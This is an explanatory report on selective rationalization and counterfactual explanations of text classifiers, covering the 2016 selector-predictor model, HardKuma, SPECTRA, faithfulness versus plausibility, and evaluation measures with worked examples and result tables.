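# Selective rationalization and counterfactual explanations of text classifiers

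## Two ways to explain why a text received its label

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort news stories by topic or film reviews into positive and negative. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which calculate the label using millions of numerical weights. Looking at the weights reveals almost nothing about why a particular text got its label, so much research on explainable AI tries to explain individual decisions.

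Two kinds of explanation use the words of the text itself to explain why it received its label. A selective rationale, or rationale, is a small set of words that a model picks out of the text and then uses alone to classify it. A counterfactual edit is a version of the text changed so that the classifier will give it a different label, called the contrast label.

### One review, two explanations

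Consider a one-line film review, "The acting is great and the score is superb", and a classifier that labels it positive. Here are one rationale and one counterfactual edit for it:

| | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | The acting is great and the score is superb | positive |
| Rationale | great | positive |
| Counterfactual edit | The acting is dull and the score is forgettable | negative |

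The model represents the rationale as a mask, a vector with a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it drops. The review has nine words and "great" is the fourth, so the mask is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The contrast label of the edit is "negative".

For the same review and the same decision, the rationale consists of one word of praise, while the edit replaces two. Why does "superb" appear in only one of these explanations?

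Someone who offers "great" as a rationale claims that this word was enough for the label. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) requires that the selected words suffice for the prediction when they replace the whole text. Offering the edit instead means claiming that this change would have altered the outcome.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) treats the two kinds of explanation as answers to different questions. It uses a textbook example in which a small decision tree predicts from four facts whether a user will read or skip a book. For one short book, the tree predicts "reads". The short length and the new thread are enough to fix that prediction, so together they answer "Why reads?". The length alone answers "Why not skips?", because the tree would predict "skips" if the book were long and everything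 else stayed the same. The change here is smaller than the set of facts that was enough for the prediction, whereas in the film review the change is larger than the set of words that was enough.

### Why one label rather than another

The idea behind counterfactual edits is older than text classifiers. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people's explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else, even when they don't name the alternative. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

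In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door, and someone who asks why is told that she was hot. That answers the question if the person expected her to leave the door shut. It doesn't help if they wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot would explain either choice.

Miller also distinguishes two meanings of "counterfactual": an imagined case in which the cause is absent, and an imagined outcome, called the foil. In a counterfactual edit of a text, the replaced words are the imagined change in the cause, and the contrast label is the foil.

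There is also a practical argument for contrastive explanations, which Miller takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Explaining a difference usually takes less information than explaining an event in full. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider", it is enough to point to the six legs; a full explanation of "beetle" would also have to cover the eyes, the wings and the missing stinger. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, do not accept that every why-question has a hidden foil. They hold that people also ask plain questions of fact, mostly out of curiosity, and want a connected causal story in reply. If they are right, an explanation without a contrast can still properly answer some questions.

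In a film-review classifier with two labels, the foil is the other label. With more labels, someone has to choose the foil, and the choice changes the explanation. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, give the example of a reading-comprehension question about how Ann and her children will travel, with four possible answers. The model answers "by train". Changing the meeting at the train station to a meeting on foot at Ann's home changes the answer to "on foot". Explaining why the model did not answer "by car" would require a different edit. Ross and colleagues object to highlighted words because a highlight supports the prediction without specifying which alternative it is supposed to rule out.

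### From marked phrases to learned rationales

Rationales began as a way to train better classifiers. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had people highlight phrases in film reviews that recommended for or against seeing the film. One author marked up 1,800 reviews, highlighting an average of between eight and nine phrases in each.

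Zaidan and colleagues then deleted one marked phrase at a time from each review and called the results contrast examples. Without "great", the example review above would become "The acting is and the score is superb". They required the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the version with the gap. In their linear classifier, which multiplies a vector of word features **x** by a vector of weights **w**, the condition for a positive review is

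**w** · **x** − **w** · **v** ≥ μ

where **v** stands for the review without the phrase and μ is the margin they wanted between the two. Training could break the condition at a cost, since some marked phrases are bound to be unhelpful. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on the test reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. These contrast examples are a distant relative of counterfactual edits. They only had to weaken the evidence for a label, though, and did not have to earn a different one.

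Two of their side results bear on what a rationale is. First, people agreed only partly on which phrases mattered. In a trial, four annotators marked averages of about 5 to about 11 phrases per review. In a few cases, one annotator took a phrase as evidence for a positive review while another took part of the same phrase, such as one beginning "Even with its numerous flaws", as evidence for a negative one. Second, a classifier trained on the marked phrases alone did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases cut out. The marked phrases held much of the useful evidence, but the remaining text held plenty more that a classifier could use.

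In 2016, Lei and colleagues trained a model without human-marked phrases, so it had to learn by itself which words to select. The model has two parts, whose names vary across the literature. A selector takes the whole text as input and produces the mask, and a predictor classifies the text from the selected words only. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still starts from this design, and *MIL-BERT* (2026) applies a selector and a predictor to very long documents.

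### Built in, or computed afterwards

A reader who sees the word "great" in bold cannot tell which of two methods selected it. A selector may have passed only "great" to the predictor, or an ordinary classifier may have used all nine words, with a separate calculation afterwards showing that "great" mattered most. Papers often call both results "rationales", but this report uses "highlight" for the second kind.

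Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several ways to compute a highlight for a finished model:

- Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace a word and measure how far the output moves.
- Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word.
- Attention methods reuse the weights with which the network combines information from different words.
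- Local surrogate methods fit a simple model that imitates the classifier in the neighbourhood of one text.

These methods all give every word a score. They are convenient because they don't require retraining the classifier, but the scores are calculated separately from the label, so they may misrepresent how the classifier produced it.

One advantage of a built-in rationale is that words outside the mask cannot have reached the predictor. They could still have affected the result, because the selector read the whole review before choosing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against accepting designers' claims that a model is inherently interpretable without further evidence. They point out that attention was once considered inherently interpretable, until several studies cast doubt on it. They argue that built-in explanations have to pass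 the same tests as those computed afterwards.

Free-text explanations differ from both rationales and counterfactuals. For the film review, a language model might write "The reviewer admires the performances and the music." The words "admires" and "performances" do not occur in the review, and no mask connects the sentence to the classifier's input. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a model trained to write explanations from sentences that people wrote learns to sound like those people, and nothing guarantees that it describes the classifier. Sun describes one check, borrowed from counterfactual edits, in which a tester inserts a word that changes the prediction and sees whether the new explanation mentions it.

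### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what determines the model's output, and plausibility is how well it matches what people mark as the evidence. An explanation can have either property without the other.

Suppose the reviews that discussed music in a classifier's training data happened to be favourable, and the classifier now labels a review positive if it contains the word "score" and negative otherwise. A highlight on "great" would seem plausible to people but would be unfaithful, because the word has no effect on the label. A developer looking for faults needs the highlight on "score", which is faithful even though it is implausible.

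*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who relies on a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

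Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that researchers can't establish whether an explanation is faithful by asking people or by checking whether it helps them make better decisions. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted words over the highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. This argument seems right about faithfulness, but it leaves researchers with indirect tests, and Jacovi and Goldberg accept that no explanation will pass all of them perfectly. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use.

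A recent legal study shows that faithfulness and plausibility can differ widely. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then applied two methods that extract passages from a case after the fact. They tested faithfulness by checking whether the classifier stayed confident when given only the extracted passages and lost confidence when those passages were removed, and the scores were strong. For plausibility, one legal expert marked passages in ten cases, and a second judged those passages along with the ones the methods extracted. The classifier's apparent reasons differed substantially from the lawyers' reasons. The size of the gap is uncertain because the study used only ten cases and one expert judged the passages, but the result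 does not support the expectation that a faithful highlight will also look sensible to a professional.

### Did the edit work?

Counterfactual edits need their own measures. Flip rate is the share of edits that change the prediction of the model being explained. Ross and colleagues count an edit only if the model switches to the chosen contrast label, so if nine out of ten edits do this, the flip rate is 90%. Validity is the share of edits that have the contrast label according to a separate judge, which may be a person or another program. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) used a separate, ready-made classifier. If the judge assigns the contrast label to six out of ten edits, validity is 60%, regardless of what the explained model predicts.

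An edit can count towards the flip rate without being valid, and the reverse, as the classifier that relies on the word "score" shows. Replacing "score" with "soundtrack" gives "The acting is great and the soundtrack is superb". The classifier switches to negative, so the edit counts towards the flip rate, but any sensible judge would still call the review positive, so the edit is not valid. The earlier edit, "The acting is dull and the score is forgettable", is valid because the judge calls it negative. But the review still contains "score", so the classifier still predicts positive and there is no flip.

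Which number matters depends on the purpose. The invalid "soundtrack" edit is more useful for understanding how this classifier behaves, because it exposes the pattern in its predictions, but it is unsuitable for creating new training examples with correct labels.

Closeness is how little of the original text an edit changes. Researchers usually measure it by edit distance, the number of words one must insert, delete or substitute, divided by the length of the original. A lower number means a closer edit. The "soundtrack" edit changes one word in nine, for a distance of 0.11, and the edit with "dull" and "forgettable" has a distance of 0.22. Without such a measure, an editor could write "I hated every minute". The judge would accept that as negative, and the classifier with the bad habit would label it negative because "score" is gone. But the distance is 1, the same as for a complete rewrite,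 and the edit doesn't show which word in the original was responsible for its label.

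## Learning to select words: the 2016 selector and predictor

Lei and colleagues trained their 2016 model on beer reviews with star ratings. The training reviews had no marked phrases, so the model had to learn which words mattered from the ratings alone. For example, one review gave a beer five stars for its look, and the model had to learn to select the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

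For each word in a review, the selector calculates the probability of keeping it. It then draws the mask at random from these probabilities, so a word with a probability of 0.9 is kept in about nine draws out of ten. The predictor calculates a rating from the kept words. Because the draws vary, the model uses different rationales for the same review during training, and those that lead to good predictions become more probable.

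Lei and colleagues built two versions of the selector. The independent version draws each word's selection independently of the others. The recurrent version works through the text in order, and the probability of selecting each word also depends on the choices already made, so it can continue a phrase it has begun or skip a word it has already selected elsewhere.

Training both parts together is circular, which *Learn from A Rationalist* calls a "chicken and egg" problem. The predictor can learn only from the words that the selector passes on, while the selector learns which words are useful from the predictor's errors. In the 2016 experiments, both versions selected poor rationales for the first few passes through the data and then improved. The recurrent version learned faster, but the final results were similar.

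### What a mask costs

Every mask has a cost, and training adjusts both networks to make the expected cost small. For a mask z and a true rating y, the cost is

cost(z) = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ · Σ zₜ + λ₂ · Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the prediction loss, the squared difference between the true rating and the rating ŷ that the predictor calculates from the kept words. Lei and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so an error of half a star out of five is 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the loss. The second term counts the kept words, and the third counts the switches between kept and dropped words, which penalizes scattered words more than whole phrases. The experimenters choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂ before training. For the beer rationales, Lei and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set λ₂ to twice λ₁.

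Here are the penalties for three masks of the film review "The acting is great and the score is superb", with λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006:

| Kept words | Mask | Words kept | Switches | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting is great | 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.0021 |
| great, score, superb | 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.0039 |
| the whole review | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.0027 |

The scattered mask has a penalty 0.0018 higher than the contiguous mask of the same size, so it is worth choosing only if it improves the prediction enough to offset the difference. If the rating predicted from "acting is great" is half a star off, the rating predicted from the three scattered words must be off by no more than about 0.45 stars.

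Keeping the whole review incurs a smaller penalty than keeping the three scattered words because it involves no switches. This happens only in very short texts. The average beer review has about 145 words, and keeping all of them would incur a penalty of about 0.043, several times the typical prediction loss. An empty mask has no penalty, so only the prediction loss stops the selector from dropping every word.

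### Why gradients stop at the mask

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This works only if the loss changes smoothly as the weights change.

A binary mask does not change smoothly as a word's probability changes. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each word and keeps the word if the number is below the word's probability. Suppose "superb" has a probability of 0.40 and the random number is 0.73. If the probability rises to 0.41, the program still drops the word and the predicted rating stays the same. The slope is zero, so it gives no indication of whether to raise or lower the probability. The mask changes only when the probability passes 0.73, where it jumps from 0 to 1 and the slope is undefined.

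The expected cost, averaged over all possible masks, does change smoothly with the probabilities. But a text of n words has 2ⁿ masks. That makes 512 for the film review and more than 10⁴³ for an average beer review, far too many to add up. Lei and colleagues therefore estimated the gradient from a few sampled masks. With p(z) for the probability of a mask and θ for the selector's weights, the derivation goes as follows:

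1. The expected cost is Σ p(z) · cost(z), summed over all masks. The selector's weights affect how probable each mask is, but not what a given mask costs, so the gradient is Σ cost(z) · ∂p(z)/∂θ.
2. The derivative of a logarithm is ∂ log p(z)/∂θ = (∂p(z)/∂θ) / p(z). Rearranged, this gives ∂p(z)/∂θ = p(z) · ∂ log p(z)/∂θ.
3. Substituting this into the first step gives Σ p(z) · cost(z) · ∂ log p(z)/∂θ. This is the average of cost(z) · ∂ log p(z)/∂θ over masks drawn from the selector.
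4. An average can be estimated from samples. The program draws a few masks, calculates the product for each, and takes the mean.

In effect, each update makes the sampled masks less probable in proportion to their loss. The method belongs to a family called REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992. Ordinary gradients are enough to train the predictor, because once the program has drawn a mask, the loss depends smoothly on the predictor's weights.

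The estimate is correct on average, but single draws can be far off. Take one word with a keep probability of 0.5, and suppose the cost is 0.1 with the word and 0.3 without it. The true slope is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so keeping the word more often would lower the cost. A draw that keeps the word gives an estimate of 0.1 × 2 = +0.2, and a draw that drops it gives 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6. These average to −0.2, but half of all draws have the wrong sign and make a useful word less likely to be kept. Longer texts add to the noise because one cost covers the whole mask. If a mask contains "great" and "the" and the prediction is good, the estimate does not show which word helped.

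One remedy is to subtract a fixed baseline from the cost. With a baseline of 0.2, both draws in the example give −0.2. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all the masks add up to 1, so their changes cancel out. With many words, a baseline reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Lei and colleagues mentioned that such techniques might make training more stable.

Other researchers had trouble with the noise. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020) reports that REINFORCE was unstable and that its results varied widely. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, report that strong penalties often overpower the weak, noisy gradient signal, so the selector ends up keeping every word or none. The problem also arises outside rationale extraction. Paulus,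 Maddison and Krause (2020), in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, note that the simplest unbiased estimators for discrete choices tend to have high variance.

### The beer-review experiment

The reviews came from the website BeerAdvocate, where users rate a beer's look, smell, taste and palate (how it feels in the mouth) and give it an overall score. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky had collected nearly 1.6 million of them for *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (2012). The researchers also wanted labels showing which aspect each sentence discussed. Crowd workers labelled 1,000 reviews, but their labels matched the researchers' own in only about 30% of cases. The researchers then recruited two people who had shown that they knew about beer. The two worked separately, and their agreement measured 0.93 on kappa, where 1 is perfect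 agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Lei and colleagues used 994 labelled reviews as a test set and trained a separate model for each aspect. People who like how a beer smells usually like the rest of it too, and the average correlation between two ratings was 63.5%. A model trained on smell ratings could therefore do well by selecting praise for the taste. To reduce this problem, they chose 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect in which the other ratings poorly predicted the rating for that aspect. They left out taste because it remained too closely correlated with the overall score.

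They measured precision, the share of selected words that lay in sentences about the right aspect. The table gives the share of words selected for each aspect, followed by the precision of each method:

| Aspect | Words selected | Linear classifier | Attention model | Independent selector | Recurrent selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13–14% | 38.3% | 80.6% | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| Smell | 7% | 21.6% | 88.4% | 93.8% | 95.1% |
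| Palate | 7% | 24.9% | 65.3% | 79.3% | 80.2% |

The linear classifier selected the single words and word pairs with the highest weights. The attention model selected the words with the highest attention weights. Both did clearly worse than the learned selectors on all three aspects.

These results were impressive for a model trained without marked phrases, but the measure was easy to score well on. In a sentence about smell, "the" counts as a correct choice just as "excellent" does, and a selector's score doesn't fall if it misses most of the relevant words. The scores also depended on the choice of training reviews, since Lei and colleagues had removed much of the correlation that would otherwise have made the selector choose the wrong sentences.

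The selector and predictor used only a small part of each review but predicted ratings almost as accurately as a network that saw the full text. In a separate test on all the aspects together, the full-text network had a mean squared error of 0.0087, equivalent to a little under half a star.

Lei and colleagues also tested the method on finding similar questions in the AskUbuntu forum, scoring each approach by how highly it ranked the similar ones. Searching with the full body of a question scored 53.0, while searching with a rationale containing about 12% of the words scored 54.6. Searching with only the title, which the asker had written as a summary, scored 60.0.

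### Stretching and clipping

Researchers soon looked for ways to pass an ordinary gradient through the mask. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) trained the 2016 model with the Gumbel trick, which replaces the yes-or-no draw with a smooth function of the keep probability and random noise. The mask values then lie strictly between 0 and 1. A word with a value of 0.02 still contributes slightly to the predictor's input, so a reader can't be sure it played no part. *Learn from A Rationalist* uses a variant that rounds every value to 0 or 1 before the predictor sees it. The gradients are approximate because they are calculated as if the rounding had a slope of 1.

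Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, found a way to get exact zeros and ones without REINFORCE. They called their distribution HardKuma, after the Kumaraswamy distribution, a flexible distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Its shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b, which the selector calculates for every word. With an interval from −0.1 to 1.1, a mask value comes about in four steps:

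1. Draw a random number u, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely.
2. Reshape it with the formula k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a).
3. Stretch it to the wider interval with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
4. Clip it: values below 0 become exactly 0, values above 1 become exactly 1, and the rest stay as they are.

In the simplest case, a and b are both 1 and the second step changes nothing. A draw of u = 0.05 stretches to −0.04, which clipping raises to 0. A draw of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and a draw of 0.95 stretches to 1.04, which clipping lowers to 1. The mask value is exactly 0 whenever u is at most 0.1/1.2, which has a probability of about 8.3%. It is exactly 1 with the same probability.

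Other values of a and b give the selector firmer control:

| a | b | Exactly 0 | Exactly 1 | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.7% | 20.6% | 63.7% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 78.0% | 0.9% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9% | 78.0% | 21.1% |

Gradients can pass because the randomness now comes from u, which doesn't depend on the selector's weights, and everything after that draw is computed by a formula. If u is 0.5 and a rises from 1 to 1.01, the mask value moves from 0.500 to about 0.504. This shifts the predicted rating slightly, and the program can calculate whether the change helped. The slope is zero where values are clipped to 0 or 1, so only draws that give a mask value between 0 and 1 pass a gradient back from the prediction loss. The slope is undefined at the clipping function's two corners, but the chance that a value falls exactly on a corner before clipping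 is zero.

The drawback is that some words are only partly kept. For each word, the trained model predicts with the most probable of three outcomes: 0, 1 or a value in between. If the in-between outcome is most probable, the mask takes an average value from the underlying distribution. Bastings and colleagues count every word with a mask value above 0 as selected.

On the beer reviews, HardKuma reached a precision of 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate, with the same 13%, 7% and 7% of words selected. Bastings and colleagues also rebuilt the 2016 model, and HardKuma's largest gain over it was on palate, where the older method reached 80.5%. They also tested both methods on film-review sentences with five labels from very negative to very positive. HardKuma got 45.8% of the labels right with about 40% of the text, compared with 42.2% for the older method and 47.4% for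 a classifier that used the full text.

### Setting the share of words in advance

With fixed penalty weights, no one knows in advance how much text the selector will keep. Lei and colleagues tuned λ₁ until their models selected similar amounts. HardKuma allows a more direct approach because the probability of an exact zero has a simple formula. The expected number of kept words is the sum of 1 − P(zₜ = 0) over all words. This sum changes smoothly with a and b, so even a word whose draw landed on 0 gets a gradient from the penalty. Bastings and colleagues calculated the expected number of switches similarly.

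Suppose the selector gives "great" in the nine-word film review the values a = 1 and b = 0.1, from the last row of the table, and gives the other eight words a = 0.1 and b = 1. The expected number of kept words is then 0.99 + 8 × 0.22 = 2.75, or 31% of the review.

To reach a chosen share, Bastings and colleagues used Lagrangian relaxation, which adjusts the penalty weight during training. The networks minimise

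prediction loss + λ · (expected share kept − target share)

while a second update moves λ in the direction that increases this sum. With a target of 20%, the review above is 11 percentage points over, so λ rises and keeping words becomes more expensive. If the share falls below the target, λ falls too, and it can even become negative and reward longer selections. In the beer experiment, the models hit the requested shares exactly. When Bastings and colleagues tried the same method with the 2016 model's binary draws, training became unstable, and in some cases the selector kept every word.

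Later systems often use a simpler penalty for missing the target. *Learn from A Rationalist* squares the difference between the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) kept and the desired number. For a text of 256 tokens and a target of 10%, the desired number is 25.6, so keeping 30 tokens gives a penalty of 4.4², or about 19, before weighting.

All of these methods still draw masks at random during training, which later deterministic selectors avoid.

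### Maximum mutual information

Later papers describe the goal of this kind of training as maximum mutual information. The mutual information between the selected words Z and the label Y is

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the text, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the selected words. With two equally common labels, H(Y) is 1 bit. If a selected phrase indicates the right label 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) formally define the goal as finding the mask with the highest mutual information among those that are short and contiguous enough.

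Classifiers are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the predictor gives the true label a low probability. The average cross-entropy is at least H(Y | Z), and the best possible predictor reaches that limit. Since the selection does not affect H(Y), lowering the cross-entropy amounts to raising the mutual information, as long as the predictor is nearly as good as it could be for the words it receives. This condition does not hold early in training.

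*Learning to Explain* (2018) used the same criterion to explain a finished model, with Y as that model's output. In the 2016 design, Y is the label in the data, so the selected words show which parts of a text go with the label. A different classifier trained on the same data might rely on other parts.

Chang and colleagues object that the criterion cannot distinguish the cause of a label from something that accompanies it. In their example, a review gives a beer a good score for smell. One sentence describes the smell, another the palate, and a third sums up the beer. They suppose that each sentence alone predicts the smell score correctly 90% of the time. All three then have the same mutual information with the score, so the criterion does not favour the sentence about smell. Lei and colleagues had faced the same difficulty when they selected less correlated reviews, so their high precision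 does not show that the training goal can find the right sentence in ordinary data.

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes looking instead at the text that remains after the selected words are removed. If a reviewer's opinion of the taste is only correlated with the appearance score, removing the taste sentence should not change what the rest of the review implies about appearance, but removing the appearance sentence should. The method selects the words whose removal changes the prediction most. Its selections matched human annotations better than those of several methods based on mutual information, by up to 10.4%. The argument assumes that the real evidence remains in the text after the misleading words are removed.

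A different weakness appears when a text contains more evidence than the predictor needs. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a comment that calls the food delicious and adds that the writer likes it very much. Either half is enough to identify the comment as positive, so once the selector has found one, adding the other barely improves the prediction, and the gradient towards it is weak. In the film review, adding "superb" likewise helps little once the selector has found "great". The criterion also doesn't require the selected words to mean anything. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows a beer review for which the selector gave the predictor only a full stop, and the predictor still produced the right label.

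## Selecting words without sampling: SPECTRA and later methods

The 2016 model and HardKuma both draw masks at random during training, so their results depend partly on chance. *SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) removes the random draws. Its selector scores each word, and a constrained optimization turns the scores into a mask, with the same scores always producing the same mask.

For word scores s, the optimization finds the mask z that maximizes

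Σ sₜ · zₜ + r · Σ zₜ · zₜ₊₁ − ½ · Σ zₜ²

Each mask value must lie between 0 and 1, and the values must add up to no more than B, the word budget. The first term favours high-scoring words. The second adds a reward r for each pair of neighbouring words in the mask, and the third is a quadratic penalty that favours spreading the weight over several words. The 2016 model only penalised long rationales, but here the budget is a hard limit, however useful extra words would be.

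### A mask worked out by hand

For example, the words in the review "Superb, moving score throughout" might have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.3, with a budget of one word and no adjacency reward.

1. Without the budget, each word contributes s · z − ½z², which is largest when z equals s. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 gives 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. These add up to 2, twice the budget.
2. To meet the budget, the program subtracts the same amount from every score before clipping.
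3. If only the first two words remain, the amount τ must satisfy (1.2 − τ) + (0.9 − τ) = 1, so τ is 0.55.
4. Subtracting 0.55 and clipping gives the mask 0.65, 0.35, 0, 0.

The table compares this mask with softmax, the usual way to turn scores into weights that add up to 1:

| Word | Score | Score − 0.55 | Mask | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1.2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| moving | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
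| score | 0.1 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.14 |
| throughout | −0.3 | −0.85 | 0 | 0.10 |

Softmax gives every word some weight, however low its score. In the mask, any word scoring below 0.55 gets exactly 0, so the predictor receives nothing from it.

The quadratic term makes the mask differentiable. Without it, the best mask would put all the weight on "superb", for a total of 1.2. Niculae and Martins (2020) explain in *LP-SparseMAP* that a small change in the scores almost never changes which mask is best, so the gradient is zero. With the quadratic term, putting all the weight on "superb" gives a total of 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, while putting 0.65 on "superb" and 0.35 on "moving" gives about 0.82. If the score of "superb" rises from 1.2 to 1.3, τ becomes 0.6 and the weights shift to 0.70 and 0.30. The slope is one half for "superb" and minus one half for "moving", and the program can calculate both exactly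 without sampling.

The slope is still zero for words well below the threshold. Raising the word "score" from 0.1 to 0.2 changes nothing, so the prediction loss gives no direct indication of whether that word would have helped. Its value can still change during training, because the selector uses the same weights for all words and texts, and updates made for other words affect it too.

### Rewarding neighbours

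Subtracting one number from every score no longer works with an adjacency reward, because a word's value then depends on its neighbours. SPECTRA therefore uses a more general procedure, which *SparseMAP* (2018) introduced and Niculae and Martins extended to problems with several interacting constraints.

The procedure treats a fractional mask as a weighted average of binary masks that fit the budget. For example, the mask (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0) is 65% of a mask that keeps only "superb" and 35% of one that keeps only "moving". The procedure averages the adjacency reward in the same way. It repeatedly searches for the best single binary mask, adjusts the scores and updates the weighted average, which ends up containing only a few masks. Each search goes through the text word by word and tracks how much of the budget it has used.

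Suppose the review "Superb acting, great score" has word scores of 1.2, 0.7, 0.9 and −0.3, and the budget is two words. Ignoring the quadratic term, "superb" and "great" have the highest total, 2.1, compared with 1.9 for "superb acting". A reward of 0.3 for selecting neighbouring words raises the total for "superb acting" to 2.2, so the method selects that phrase instead. Guerreiro and Martins used rewards of only 0.001 or 0.005, though their effect depends on the size of the word scores.

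### Words that are only partly kept

In the first example, "moving" counts as selected but reaches the predictor at about a third of its normal strength. A reader who saw "superb" and "moving" highlighted would not know that one had counted for nearly twice as much as the other.

Guerreiro and Martins deal with this by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature, which they set between 0.05 and 0.2 in training and to 0.001 in testing. Low temperatures magnify the differences between scores. At 0.2, the scores 1.2 and 0.9 become 6 and 4.5, and the mask is 1, 0, 0, 0. In this example, "superb" and "moving" share the weight only if their original scores differ by less than the temperature. At test time, that means a difference of less than 0.001, so fractional masks should be very rare. However, the predictor may learn from partly kept words in training and then have to work without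 them at test time.

### Results against the sampled methods

Guerreiro and Martins trained each method five times with different random starting points. The budget was 20% of the words for the film reviews and news stories, 15% for the hotel reviews and 10% for the beer reviews. They found that the 2016 method tended to keep either the whole text or nothing, so at test time they made it keep a fixed number of its highest-scoring words.

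The table gives averages over five runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets. F1 combines precision with recall (the share of the correct items that a method finds), and a perfect score is 1.

| Test | 2016 method | HardKuma | SPECTRA | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, F1 | 0.76 (0.71–0.80) | 0.80 (0.80–0.81) | 0.80 (0.79–0.81) | 0.83 |
| News topics, F1 | 0.92 (0.92–0.92) | 0.90 (0.87–0.88) | 0.92 (0.92–0.93) | 0.93 |
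| Long film reviews, F1 | 0.84 (0.72–0.88) | 0.87 (0.90–0.91) | 0.90 (0.89–0.90) | 0.90 |
| Hotel location, F1 | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.87 |
| Beer appearance, squared error | 0.018 (0.016–0.020) | 0.019 (0.016–0.020) | 0.017 (0.016–0.019) | 0.019 |
| Overlap with human marks, beer, F1 | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) | – |
| Overlap with human marks, hotels, F1 | 0.16 (0.12–0.30) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) | – |

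SPECTRA predicts about as well as HardKuma. Its apparent lead on news topics and long film reviews is doubtful. HardKuma's published averages for these tasks fall outside the ranges reported with them, so some of those figures must be wrong.

SPECTRA's main advantage over HardKuma is that a single training run is unlikely to fail. On the beer reviews, some HardKuma runs selected no words at all, although its best run matched the human marks far better than any SPECTRA run. On the hotel reviews, HardKuma matched the marks better on average.

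A method that avoids random draws can still fail to control the length of its rationales. Guerreiro and Martins also tested a sampling-free attention method that favours equal weights for neighbouring words. It does not limit how many words it keeps, and on the beer reviews it kept an average of 3% in one run and 98% in another.

The best budget depends on the length of the text. For a 20-word sentence, a budget of 2% is less than half a word. In single runs, cutting the budget from 20% to 2% left F1 at 0.89 on long film reviews but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.58 on single sentences.

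SPECTRA is also slower to train than HardKuma. One pass through the training data took 600 seconds versus 120 on the long film reviews, and 20 versus 18 on the single sentences.

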